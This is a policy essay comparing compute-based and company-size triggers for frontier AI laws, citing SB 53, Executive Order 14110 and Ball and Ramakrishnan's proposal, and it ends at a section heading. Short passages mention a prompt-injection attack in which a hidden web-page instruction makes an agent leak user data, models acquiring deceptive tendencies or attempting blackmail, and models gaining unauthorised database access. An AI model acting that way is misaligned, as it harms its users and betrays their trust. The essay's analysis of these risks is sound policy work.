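# Regulating frontier AI companies by their size instead of by their models

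## What can trigger a frontier AI law

Every statute needs a coverage trigger, the condition that decides who or what its duties apply to. A law with a bad trigger will bind the wrong people, even if its duties are sensible. Most early proposals for regulating frontier AI used a property of a model as the trigger, almost always the amount of computing power that went into making it. Entity-based regulation instead uses features of the developer, such as its revenue or yearly research spending, and its duties address the company's activities as a whole.

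Developers train foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

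People use "frontier" in two senses, as Toner and Fist pointed out after a series of expert workshops on how to define it. Some mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances. Others use it more loosely for any model above a certain level of risk. Over time, a model can stop meeting the first definition but still meet the second. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 and is now far behind it, but it may still pose whatever risk it posed then.

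Few companies develop frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in late 2026, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek behind them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten frontier firms in the United States in mid-2025 and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

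To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the speed at which they are performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 chips for a year.

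People often confuse the total number of operations used to train a model with the number of operations per second. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, gave the regulatory threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require more than 300 billion A100 chips.

Training compute became the usual proxy for dangerous capability around 2023, mainly because of research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and the number of parameters. The model's abilities also improve, but less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. But if new abilities do tend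 to appear first in the largest training runs, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear, then those runs are the obvious place for a regulator to look.

Compute also had practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it against the chip-hours it bills. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law generally ends up with a weaker model. And because the biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without the law having to name them. Compute therefore served from the start partly as a rough measure of the company's wealth.

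The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical criteria for the models that companies would have to report (Federal Register, 2023). Until it did so, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer had used mainly biological sequence data. The same passage set a threshold for computing clusters based on speed, at 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

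The passage gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that the most capable models of the time had taken 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer to train, so a model above the threshold would be a step into unknown territory. The threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had identified it as the point where models become dangerous. Most supporters treated it as a rough way to identify the next generation of models. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which covered models already on the market.

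President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. California legislators had already used its number in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law of September 2025.

### Models, uses and companies

A frontier AI law can have three kinds of trigger. The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" use one based on the model. They presume that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and they require its provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

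A model-based trigger can depend on a model's capabilities rather than the number of computing operations used to train it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to test models for advanced cyber capabilities using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers join the scheme voluntarily, and under the order's own terms it cannot be read as authorizing a licensing system.

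Use-based regulation attaches duties to particular applications of AI. Texas legislators considered a bill of this type, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers and distributors of AI, as well as corporate users that weren't small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, banking or insurance. These duties applied regardless of the model's size, so a simple program for sorting job applications would have needed the same paperwork as a frontier model doing the same work.

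Under entity-based regulation, a characteristic of the developer triggers the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample clause that would cover anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. American financial regulation similarly applies different rules to institutions of different sizes.

A single law can use several of these triggers. The AI Act has a compute threshold, but it also regulates "high-risk" systems and bans certain practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly people. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

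### What triggers the law and what its duties cover

A lawmaker can decide what brings a developer under the law separately from what the developer must then do, but arguments over "model-based" and "entity-based" regulation tend to treat these as one question. For example, a compute threshold could trigger a duty to vet employees, and a spending threshold could trigger a duty to publish a document about every model. The table gives one rule for each combination of trigger and duty.

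| | Duties concern models | Duties concern the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model trigger | EU AI Act: the provider of a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations must evaluate that model and reduce its risks | Hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe: a developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties about its general practices, such as detecting insider threats |
| Company trigger | Illustration from Ball and Ramakrishnan: a large developer must publish an up-to-date statement of intended behaviour covering each model it offers to the public | Option that Ball and Ramakrishnan list without endorsing: a large developer must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

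Only the top-left cell holds an enacted rule. SB 53 spans the table, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. Compute alone triggers some of its duties. Any developer with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases a new one, which is a duty about models. The developer also has a duty about its conduct, because it must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models, along with many other topics.

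Objections to a frontier AI law are easier to judge if we separate the law's trigger, which determines when it applies, from the duties it imposes. The complaint that cheaper computing will soon push hundreds of harmless models over a compute threshold is about the trigger, and a company test might address it. If a law does nothing about a developer who lets a foreign government steal its research secrets, lawmakers could fix this by changing the duties, without changing the compute threshold.

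### Why every trigger is a proxy

A frontier AI law is meant to prevent severe harm, or at least to warn of it. Because that harm lies in the future, the law needs a condition that someone can check now. It therefore uses a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to go along with what matters. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for judgement, which a licensing office cannot measure on the spot.

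Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and Bullock and colleagues warn that definitions built from nested proxies are prone to drift from their purpose. Triggers based directly on capability or risk have other problems. Developers can generally measure a model's capabilities only after training it, which is late if the law is meant to govern training, and good tests of general-purpose models are hard to build. Risk is even harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

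Company size is also a proxy. Lawmakers can use a company's research budget, which is harmless in itself, to estimate how likely the company is to be building the most capable systems and how well it can bear the cost of compliance.

A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses cases the law is meant to reach. For example, a compute threshold designed for giant language models would not cover a tool like MegaSyn, which is specialised for drug discovery. When researchers set MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

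A trigger is over-inclusive when it catches cases the law is not meant to reach. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised this worry when he asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model the size of 10^26 operations, ABC News reported.

A company test can miss firms that should be regulated or cover firms that shouldn't be. A revenue threshold leaves out a small firm with a dangerous model. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for further legislation. A test based on revenue alone would also cover supermarket chains, so a workable company test has to count spending on AI in particular or be combined with a model test, as in California.

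Moving a compute threshold usually reduces either over-inclusion or under-inclusion but increases the other, and it can affect many models. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 operations and no known model had passed 10^26. Coverage also changes even if the threshold stays the same. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. If the law is meant to cover only the cutting edge, that growth is over-inclusion because most of those 200 models will be well behind it, but they may all belong if the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger.

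Drafters can also combine tests, using "or" to avoid missing models that should be covered, or "and" to avoid covering too many. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so that it would also cover newer, more efficient models. The final text dropped the performance test and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million to train, so that models would no longer be covered once falling computing prices made them cheap to train.

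People also change their behaviour to stay below thresholds. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist recall that many people responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. They expected strict rules tied to compute to encourage similarly creative accounting among AI developers. A company could try to stay below a threshold for research spending by dividing its budget among subsidiaries.

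How much a threshold's errors matter depends on the duties it triggers. Covering too many developers does little harm if they only have to notify the government, but much more if they have to apply for a licence. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to decide who must report and who must test their models. They would generally base the choice of safeguards on the results of those tests.

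Lawmakers have practical reasons to accept a loose proxy for danger. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A thorough examination of a finished model would measure danger far better than a count of computing operations or a figure from the company's accounts, but it would do badly on all three criteria.

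## The proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for a company trigger in July 2025 through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. They recommend that a frontier AI statute cover large developers regardless of which models they are building, and that many of its duties concern how the company behaves. They deliberately left open how strict the law should be, a question on which they partly disagree. Ramakrishnan writes on tort law, and the two have different views on how far regulation should replace ordinary lawsuits over harm caused by AI.

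Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In June 2026 he announced a move to OpenAI, one of the companies the proposed rule would cover. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he was to lead a new team working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance.

He had moved towards the idea in an earlier essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which pointed out that compute is a cost for developers even when no law penalises it. By April 2025 he had an alternative. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed building frontier regulation around the corporate entity, because he expected the concept of a company to go out of date much more slowly than the concept of a model.

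### Why the company and not the model

Developers usually connect a model to software that gives it tools and instructions, called scaffolding, and they often combine several models in one product. An attacker might hide instructions on a web page that cause an AI agent reading it to reveal its user's private data. How much harm this does depends on what the agent can access, what filters the developer has installed and how quickly the developer's staff notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety is often a property of a developer's systems and processes. They add that this kind of attack could do great damage even if the model itself has no catastrophic abilities.

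They take the point partly from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that AI safety is not a property of models, and they also cite Cullen O'Keefe's reply that it sometimes is. For example, if a thief copies a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's filters and monitoring no longer protect anyone. The argument is therefore only that safety is often not a property of models, which is enough to show that a law concerned only with models will leave things out. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives the current examples of OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. These systems use models to operate a computer, and Sexton expects rules written for models to miss them.

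Companies also change more slowly than their products. Ball observed in April 2025 that developers were already adjusting their models' parameters almost every week. Three months later, he and Ramakrishnan cited models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sexton's May 2026 list of seven frontier models included none of these three, but it did include other models from all three companies.

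A legislator without technical training can follow this sort of change. Finding out which companies spend billions of dollars on AI is easier than working out how much a new training method improves a model's abilities. A high spending threshold also leaves a regulator with few companies to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this important because governments have few staff who understand the technology.

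Their remaining argument is that the main purpose of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out how serious the risks are. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. If a law applies only after someone has answered those questions about a particular model, it cannot do much to help answer them.

This is a good argument against triggers based on dangerous capabilities. It doesn't favour a spending threshold over a compute threshold, because a developer can check either one before anyone knows what the model can do. The case against compute thresholds depends on a separate claim, that compute has become a poor guide to a model's ability.

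### The sample wording

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted two definitions to show how a legislature could write the trigger. One describes an activity, "covered artificial intelligence research and development", which includes any work intended to develop or train an advanced AI model, particularly a deep neural network or something comparable, on large, varied datasets of language or other material. The work must also have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform many kinds of intellectual tasks, solve problems in different fields, and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person.

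The part about aims does the most to determine which companies are covered. A supermarket's sales forecasts wouldn't count, however much the supermarket spent on them, because nobody expects a forecasting program to do general intellectual work. Software for driving a car probably wouldn't count either. The word "foreseeable" makes it harder for a company to avoid regulation by calling a general-purpose model a customer-service tool.

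The other definition says that a "covered frontier developer" is a person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on this research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Suppose a company spends $700 million in 2027 and budgets $1.2 billion for 2028. The law covers it in 2028 because of its plans. If it spends the $1.2 billion and then cuts its budget to $600 million for 2029, the law still covers it in 2029 because of what it spent the year before. The law stops covering it in 2030 if its planned spending stays below $1 billion. If the definition counted only past spending, a well-funded new company could spend several billion dollars in its first year before the law applied.

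The wording still depends on models, since someone has to decide which ones are "advanced". But that decision only affects which spending counts, and a dispute over $200 million wouldn't change whether a company that spends $5 billion a year is regulated. A compute threshold leads to more of these disputes because one developer may release many models of different sizes, and some are likely to be close to the threshold.

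Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. Michigan's House Bill 4668 resembles their version but has a much lower threshold. It covers organisations that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The sample definitions do not address subsidiaries, although the paper points to existing legal tests for treating related companies as one. Ball's later draft statute does define "affiliate".

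### Banks, drugs and frontier AI

American law often uses a company's size to decide which rules apply to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below a threshold in federal labour law and are exempt from some record-keeping duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think financial regulation is the most useful precedent for AI, and contrast it with drug regulation.

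Drug regulators mainly assess individual drugs. A drug takes years to develop, through a process that changes little from one year to the next. Once the pills have shipped, nothing the manufacturer does will normally make them more dangerous. Financial regulators apply many of their rules to the institution, partly because financial products change quickly and partly because the bank continues to provide them. If the bank's internal processes fail, a safe account can become risky overnight.

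A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is more like the bank account. After release, the developer continues to change the model, its filters and the tools it can use, and a mistake in any of these can affect every user at once. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how frontier AI laws have inherited from product regulation the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties start when a product enters the market. These assumptions leave gaps when a company uses its own AI systems for high-stakes internal tasks.

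The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ball acknowledges that developers often cannot monitor how people use these models, and that anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards, frequently at little cost. The developer loses control of the model once it is released, as a drug company does with a drug it has shipped. But a downloaded model can become more dangerous over time, because other people can retrain it or connect it to better tools. Supervising the developer after release won't prevent that. The decision to release matters most, so a check on the model before release, similar to drug approval, seems a better fit.

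The two industries are also more alike than the contrast implies. Drug regulators inspect factories, since a badly run one can spoil an approved drug. Consumer protection laws regulate particular financial products, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. For their account of financial regulation, they cite a 2019 law review article by Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz, whose title describes the regulation of entities and of activities as "complementary approaches". The precedent supports adding company rules to model rules more than it supports choosing between them.

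Large banks can also harm people who have never dealt with them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same of frontier developers. They imagine an AI system that is used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. One flaw in it could cause failures throughout the economy. Ball had earlier said that governing such firms would probably require a "macroprudential" posture, a term from bank supervision for protecting the financial system as a whole. Bank supervisors have agreed measures to watch, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses, but there is no equivalent for AI developers, so a supervisor would have to rely much more on what the companies report about themselves.

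### Why they reject use-based rules for frontier risks

Lawmakers could also regulate what people do with models, which would avoid the need to define the models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules of this kind make sense, and note that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But they think such rules come too late for the risks that concern them most. If a model acquires a tendency to deceive people, it probably does so during training, and a business that later buys access to it has little chance of noticing. The model may even harm its own user, for example by attempting blackmail.

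Ball had previously given the hypothetical example of criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law regulates only uses, the police must pursue 10,000 cases, while the developer may have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000.

They also argue that use-based rules can cost more than rules for developers, because so many more organisations use AI than build it. The Texas bill HB 1709 is their main example. Its definition of a "decision" took in small steps on the way to hiring someone or granting a loan. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, since the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. Asking a language model to help draft the job description might have had the same result. (They use a small business in this example, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that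 merely used AI. It would work just as well with a larger employer.)

But the bill is a poor test of use-based rules for frontier risks. It concerned access to jobs and services, and much of the burden came from one loose definition that its drafters could have tightened. It also treated simple prediction software and general-purpose models alike. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) criticises this practice more generally, because policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive systems, and some of the assumptions behind those tools fail for generative ones. Use-based laws can also be narrow. Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent and puts no impractical restrictions on the software involved. The objection about timing is stronger, because even a well-drafted rule for users can't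 make them responsible for defects they can't detect.

### From disclosure to nuclear-style inspection

A legislature that adopts the spending trigger still has to choose which duties to impose. The lightest duties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would require developers to disclose information about their riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing and important internal uses of models, and to report when a particularly dangerous ability had plausibly appeared. The heaviest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power, in which operators need a licence for each site, inspectors check the plant continuously, and staff must obtain security clearances and complete formal training.

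One intermediate option is to require a company to write and adopt a plan for managing new kinds of risk. A stricter law could require the company to set up internal bodies that enforce the plan, or to bring in independent safety auditors before making decisions that the plan classes as high-stakes. How burdensome these options are depends on the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the burden of an audit is hard to judge without knowing which safety and security standards the auditor will apply.

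The only duty they come close to endorsing is "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind". Ball himself preferred a voluntary scheme at the time. Under his private governance framework, the government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He distrusted a central regulator partly because companies tend to gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. He also worried that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, would lobby such an agency to slow the technology down.

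*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls regulation proportionate when the obligations match the risk and the organisation has the resources to comply. This standard can help a legislature choose among the options. A billion-dollar research budget is strong evidence that a company can afford to comply, but weaker evidence that its work is dangerous. A budget of that size can therefore justify a disclosure rule more easily than a licensing system. A legislature should want more direct evidence of risk before it requires licences.

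### Reporting without defining a "new model"

Many transparency proposals require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, so the law must define what counts as new. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and files its report. In February it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In March it lets the model control a computer, and in April it links several copies to divide up a long task. The developer has trained nothing from scratch since January, but by April the product may have abilities that the report didn't cover.

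If every change to the parameters counts as a new model, a developer that updates weekly must file about fifty reports a year for each model, most of them about trivial changes. If only a large training run counts, the law doesn't cover what happened in March and April. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write a good definition between these extremes, because the technology changes quickly and nobody is sure which technical features create the risk. Laws that cover a company's internal use of AI have the same problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds it unclear which modifications require a new assessment under these laws.

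They propose that covered developers report at regular intervals instead. Each report would say whether the company had discovered major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, the company might also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase its systems' abilities or the risk of severe harm. With quarterly reports, the developer in the example would describe the February and March changes at the end of March. If it expected the April change to make the system much more capable, it would have to disclose the decision without waiting for the next report. These requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

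The same approach works for the proposed rule on statements of intended behaviour, because a company can divide its products into models however it likes as long as a statement covers each one.

In practice, the developer will still be the first to decide what "substantial" means. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that new abilities will remain difficult to detect and measure. But the regular reports provide a second chance to catch a mistake. If the company wrongly treats a change as minor, it must still report within a few months any major new ability it finds. Under a release-based rule, the change might never appear in a report.

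This advantage comes from the reporting duty, not the spending trigger, because a legislature could require the same periodic reports from any developer that had trained a model above a compute threshold.

### Mixed triggers and the authors' doubts

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would regulate the whole conduct of any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or has spent at least $100 million on the compute for one. The law could also cover only developers that meet a spending test. They call this a potentially sensible intermediate step towards a purer company trigger, although it would retain some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

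Other writers who dislike fixed compute thresholds want to improve the definition of a frontier model. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado doesn't discuss the Carnegie paper but makes a similar complaint that compute thresholds will soon cover hundreds of models while missing smaller ones with the same abilities. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sexton also prefers a flexible definition, ideally one based on capabilities.

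Unlike a spending threshold, such a definition could exempt a large company's harmless models and cover a small company's dangerous one. But it would depend on the contested measurements that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to keep out of the trigger. Their objection was stronger in mid-2025 than it is now, at least for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie paper had already allowed, in a note, that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, provided that legislators draft the trigger cautiously.

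Ball and Ramakrishnan are "fairly confident" that company-based rules should play a significant part in regulating frontier AI, but they present their proposal as exploratory. They say that they could be wrong about how large that part should be, and that the choice among spending tests and mixed tests needs more research. They don't apply the idea to narrow systems such as facial recognition. They also admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, although they think the leading companies would still need their own rules.

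Two months after the paper appeared, California adopted SB 53, whose trigger combines company size with training compute. The law does not cover a company that spends billions of dollars on AI research but trains no model with more than 10^26 operations. How often that happens depends on how well training compute identifies the most capable models.

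## What training-compute thresholds measure and where they fail

A compute threshold works only if the models above it are usually the most capable. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that they are. It uses training and benchmark data for 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 to estimate how performance rises with compute, allowing for each model's release date and developer. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Developers' own techniques mattered more away from the frontier.

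Because the estimates adjust for release date, this finding mainly applies to models of a similar age. Developers have learned to get more out of each operation, so a model just below the 10^26-operation threshold in 2026 may be much more capable than one just above it in 2023.

### Why compute is practical to use

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, so it knows early whether the law will cover the model. Some duties only make sense with this much notice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of rules about training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it finds out only after deployment that the law covers its model.

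Cloud providers' billing records make large training runs hard to hide. This check is weaker if the developer owns its data centres, because an outsider then needs access to the developer's own records or equipment.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on, even if nobody has settled exactly how to count training compute, because models often differ in it by a factor of ten or more. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity.

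### Four families of threshold

The California working group published its final report in June 2025, three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The report sorted possible thresholds into four types and gave an example of each from another area of regulation.

| Family | What an AI law could measure | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping records of work injuries |
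| Cost-level | Compute used to train a model | A plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on its type |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | The European Union applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

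The group classed training compute as a cost, but it is measured for a single model, so a law that uses it as a threshold is still triggered by a model.

The group's main advice was to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent people from misusing a model, they can look at how it performs on tests of the relevant abilities. If they are worried about large-scale disruption, the number of users is a better guide.

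The group considered generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by measures such as head count. Such thresholds might also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. These are good objections to counting employees or total revenue, but they are weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold for spending on AI research, which ignores the rest of a company's business. That threshold could still miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

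The group wrote that compute may be the most attractive of the cost-level measures, because dataset size and spending are harder to compare across developers. Anyone designing a spending threshold would also have to deal with that difficulty. The group advised against using compute alone, and thought that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. Thresholds based on risk tests or on a model's effects seemed promising to the group for safety policy, but not yet practical.

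Arnold and Bernardo commented on the group's draft in April. They agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to developer-level thresholds "at present". One reason was that the special problems of foundation models come from the models, while the companies that make them vary widely.

Their support came with conditions, and they considered regular updating perhaps the most important. They wanted a competent body to review the threshold on a predictable schedule. They also wanted the law to state its purpose, so that this body could not extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. Their other recommendations were exemptions, lighter duties for some developers, and capability tests alongside the compute count. A statute that only sets a threshold of 10^26 operations meets none of these conditions.

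### What counts as training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, one post-training method, developers have the model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely.

When compute thresholds first appeared, pretraining used roughly 99 percent of training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, so it hardly mattered whether a law counted anything else. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow. SB 53 deals with this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later modifications along with the original training run.

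Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder questions about which compute the law should count. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, and the law could count the compute used to generate it. It could also count the compute lost when a training run fails partway through and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or the compute used for an experimental technique that turns out to do nothing.

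Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 8 × 10^25 for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9.5 × 10^25 is just under the threshold. The developer also uses 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 0.6 × 10^25 to repeat part of the run after a hardware fault. Counting either of these would put the model over the threshold, though its abilities would be the same. Two states could therefore adopt the same threshold and disagree about whether it covers this model.

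Continual learning would cause more trouble for compute thresholds. Today's developers mostly finish training a model before they release it, but future models may keep learning while people use them. If the law counted all the compute used to run such a model, a popular one could cross the threshold simply because it had many users. If the law counted only the initial training, it would leave out everything the model learned afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a law could distinguish training from ordinary use by how intensively the developer updates the model's parameters, but they doubt that the boundary would be clear in practice.

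The last example concerns AI that does AI research. A covered model might help its developer discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model with less than 10^26 operations. A legislature might want to cover the new model because a covered model helped create it. But human researchers may have done much of the work, and the new model may in turn help design a third.

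Legislators can answer all of these questions, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, and an agency could publish detailed rules for counting. The answers make no difference for a training run several times larger than the threshold, but they matter for one close to it, which is where a company trying to avoid the law would aim. The regulator would then have to audit the company's training records, which takes time and money and doesn't in itself make the model safer. A threshold for research spending also raises accounting questions.

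### Reasoning models and inference compute

Even a perfect count of training compute would be of little use if it no longer identified the most capable models. The first major sign of this came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 instead of the much larger successor to GPT-4 that many people had expected. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering, and it did significantly better than its rivals in mathematics and programming.

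OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models on the same kinds of task. Ball and Ramakrishnan report disagreement about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but they think it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Google, DeepSeek and nearly all other frontier developers adopted the same approach.

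Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses inference compute. The same model generally does better on a hard problem if it has more time to work. A criminal who can pay for a long search for software vulnerabilities may therefore get more dangerous results than one who can pay only for a short search, even though the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

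Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute still matters because, of two models given the same inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better. This is a fair defence of training compute as one factor among several. But a threshold has to sort models that differ in other ways too, and o1-mini did better than many larger models that had not been trained to reason.

Even within one company, a newer model can use less training compute than its predecessor. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI didn't expect GPT-6 to repeat the pattern.

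Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. He pointed to reports that the leading developers' latest large runs had disappointed them, and to researchers who blamed a shortage of good training text. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and he thought a regulator would have to interpret that wording very broadly to capture what makes a reasoning model capable.

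He was right about the importance of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But pretraining had not ended, at least at OpenAI.

### What pretraining loss says about compute

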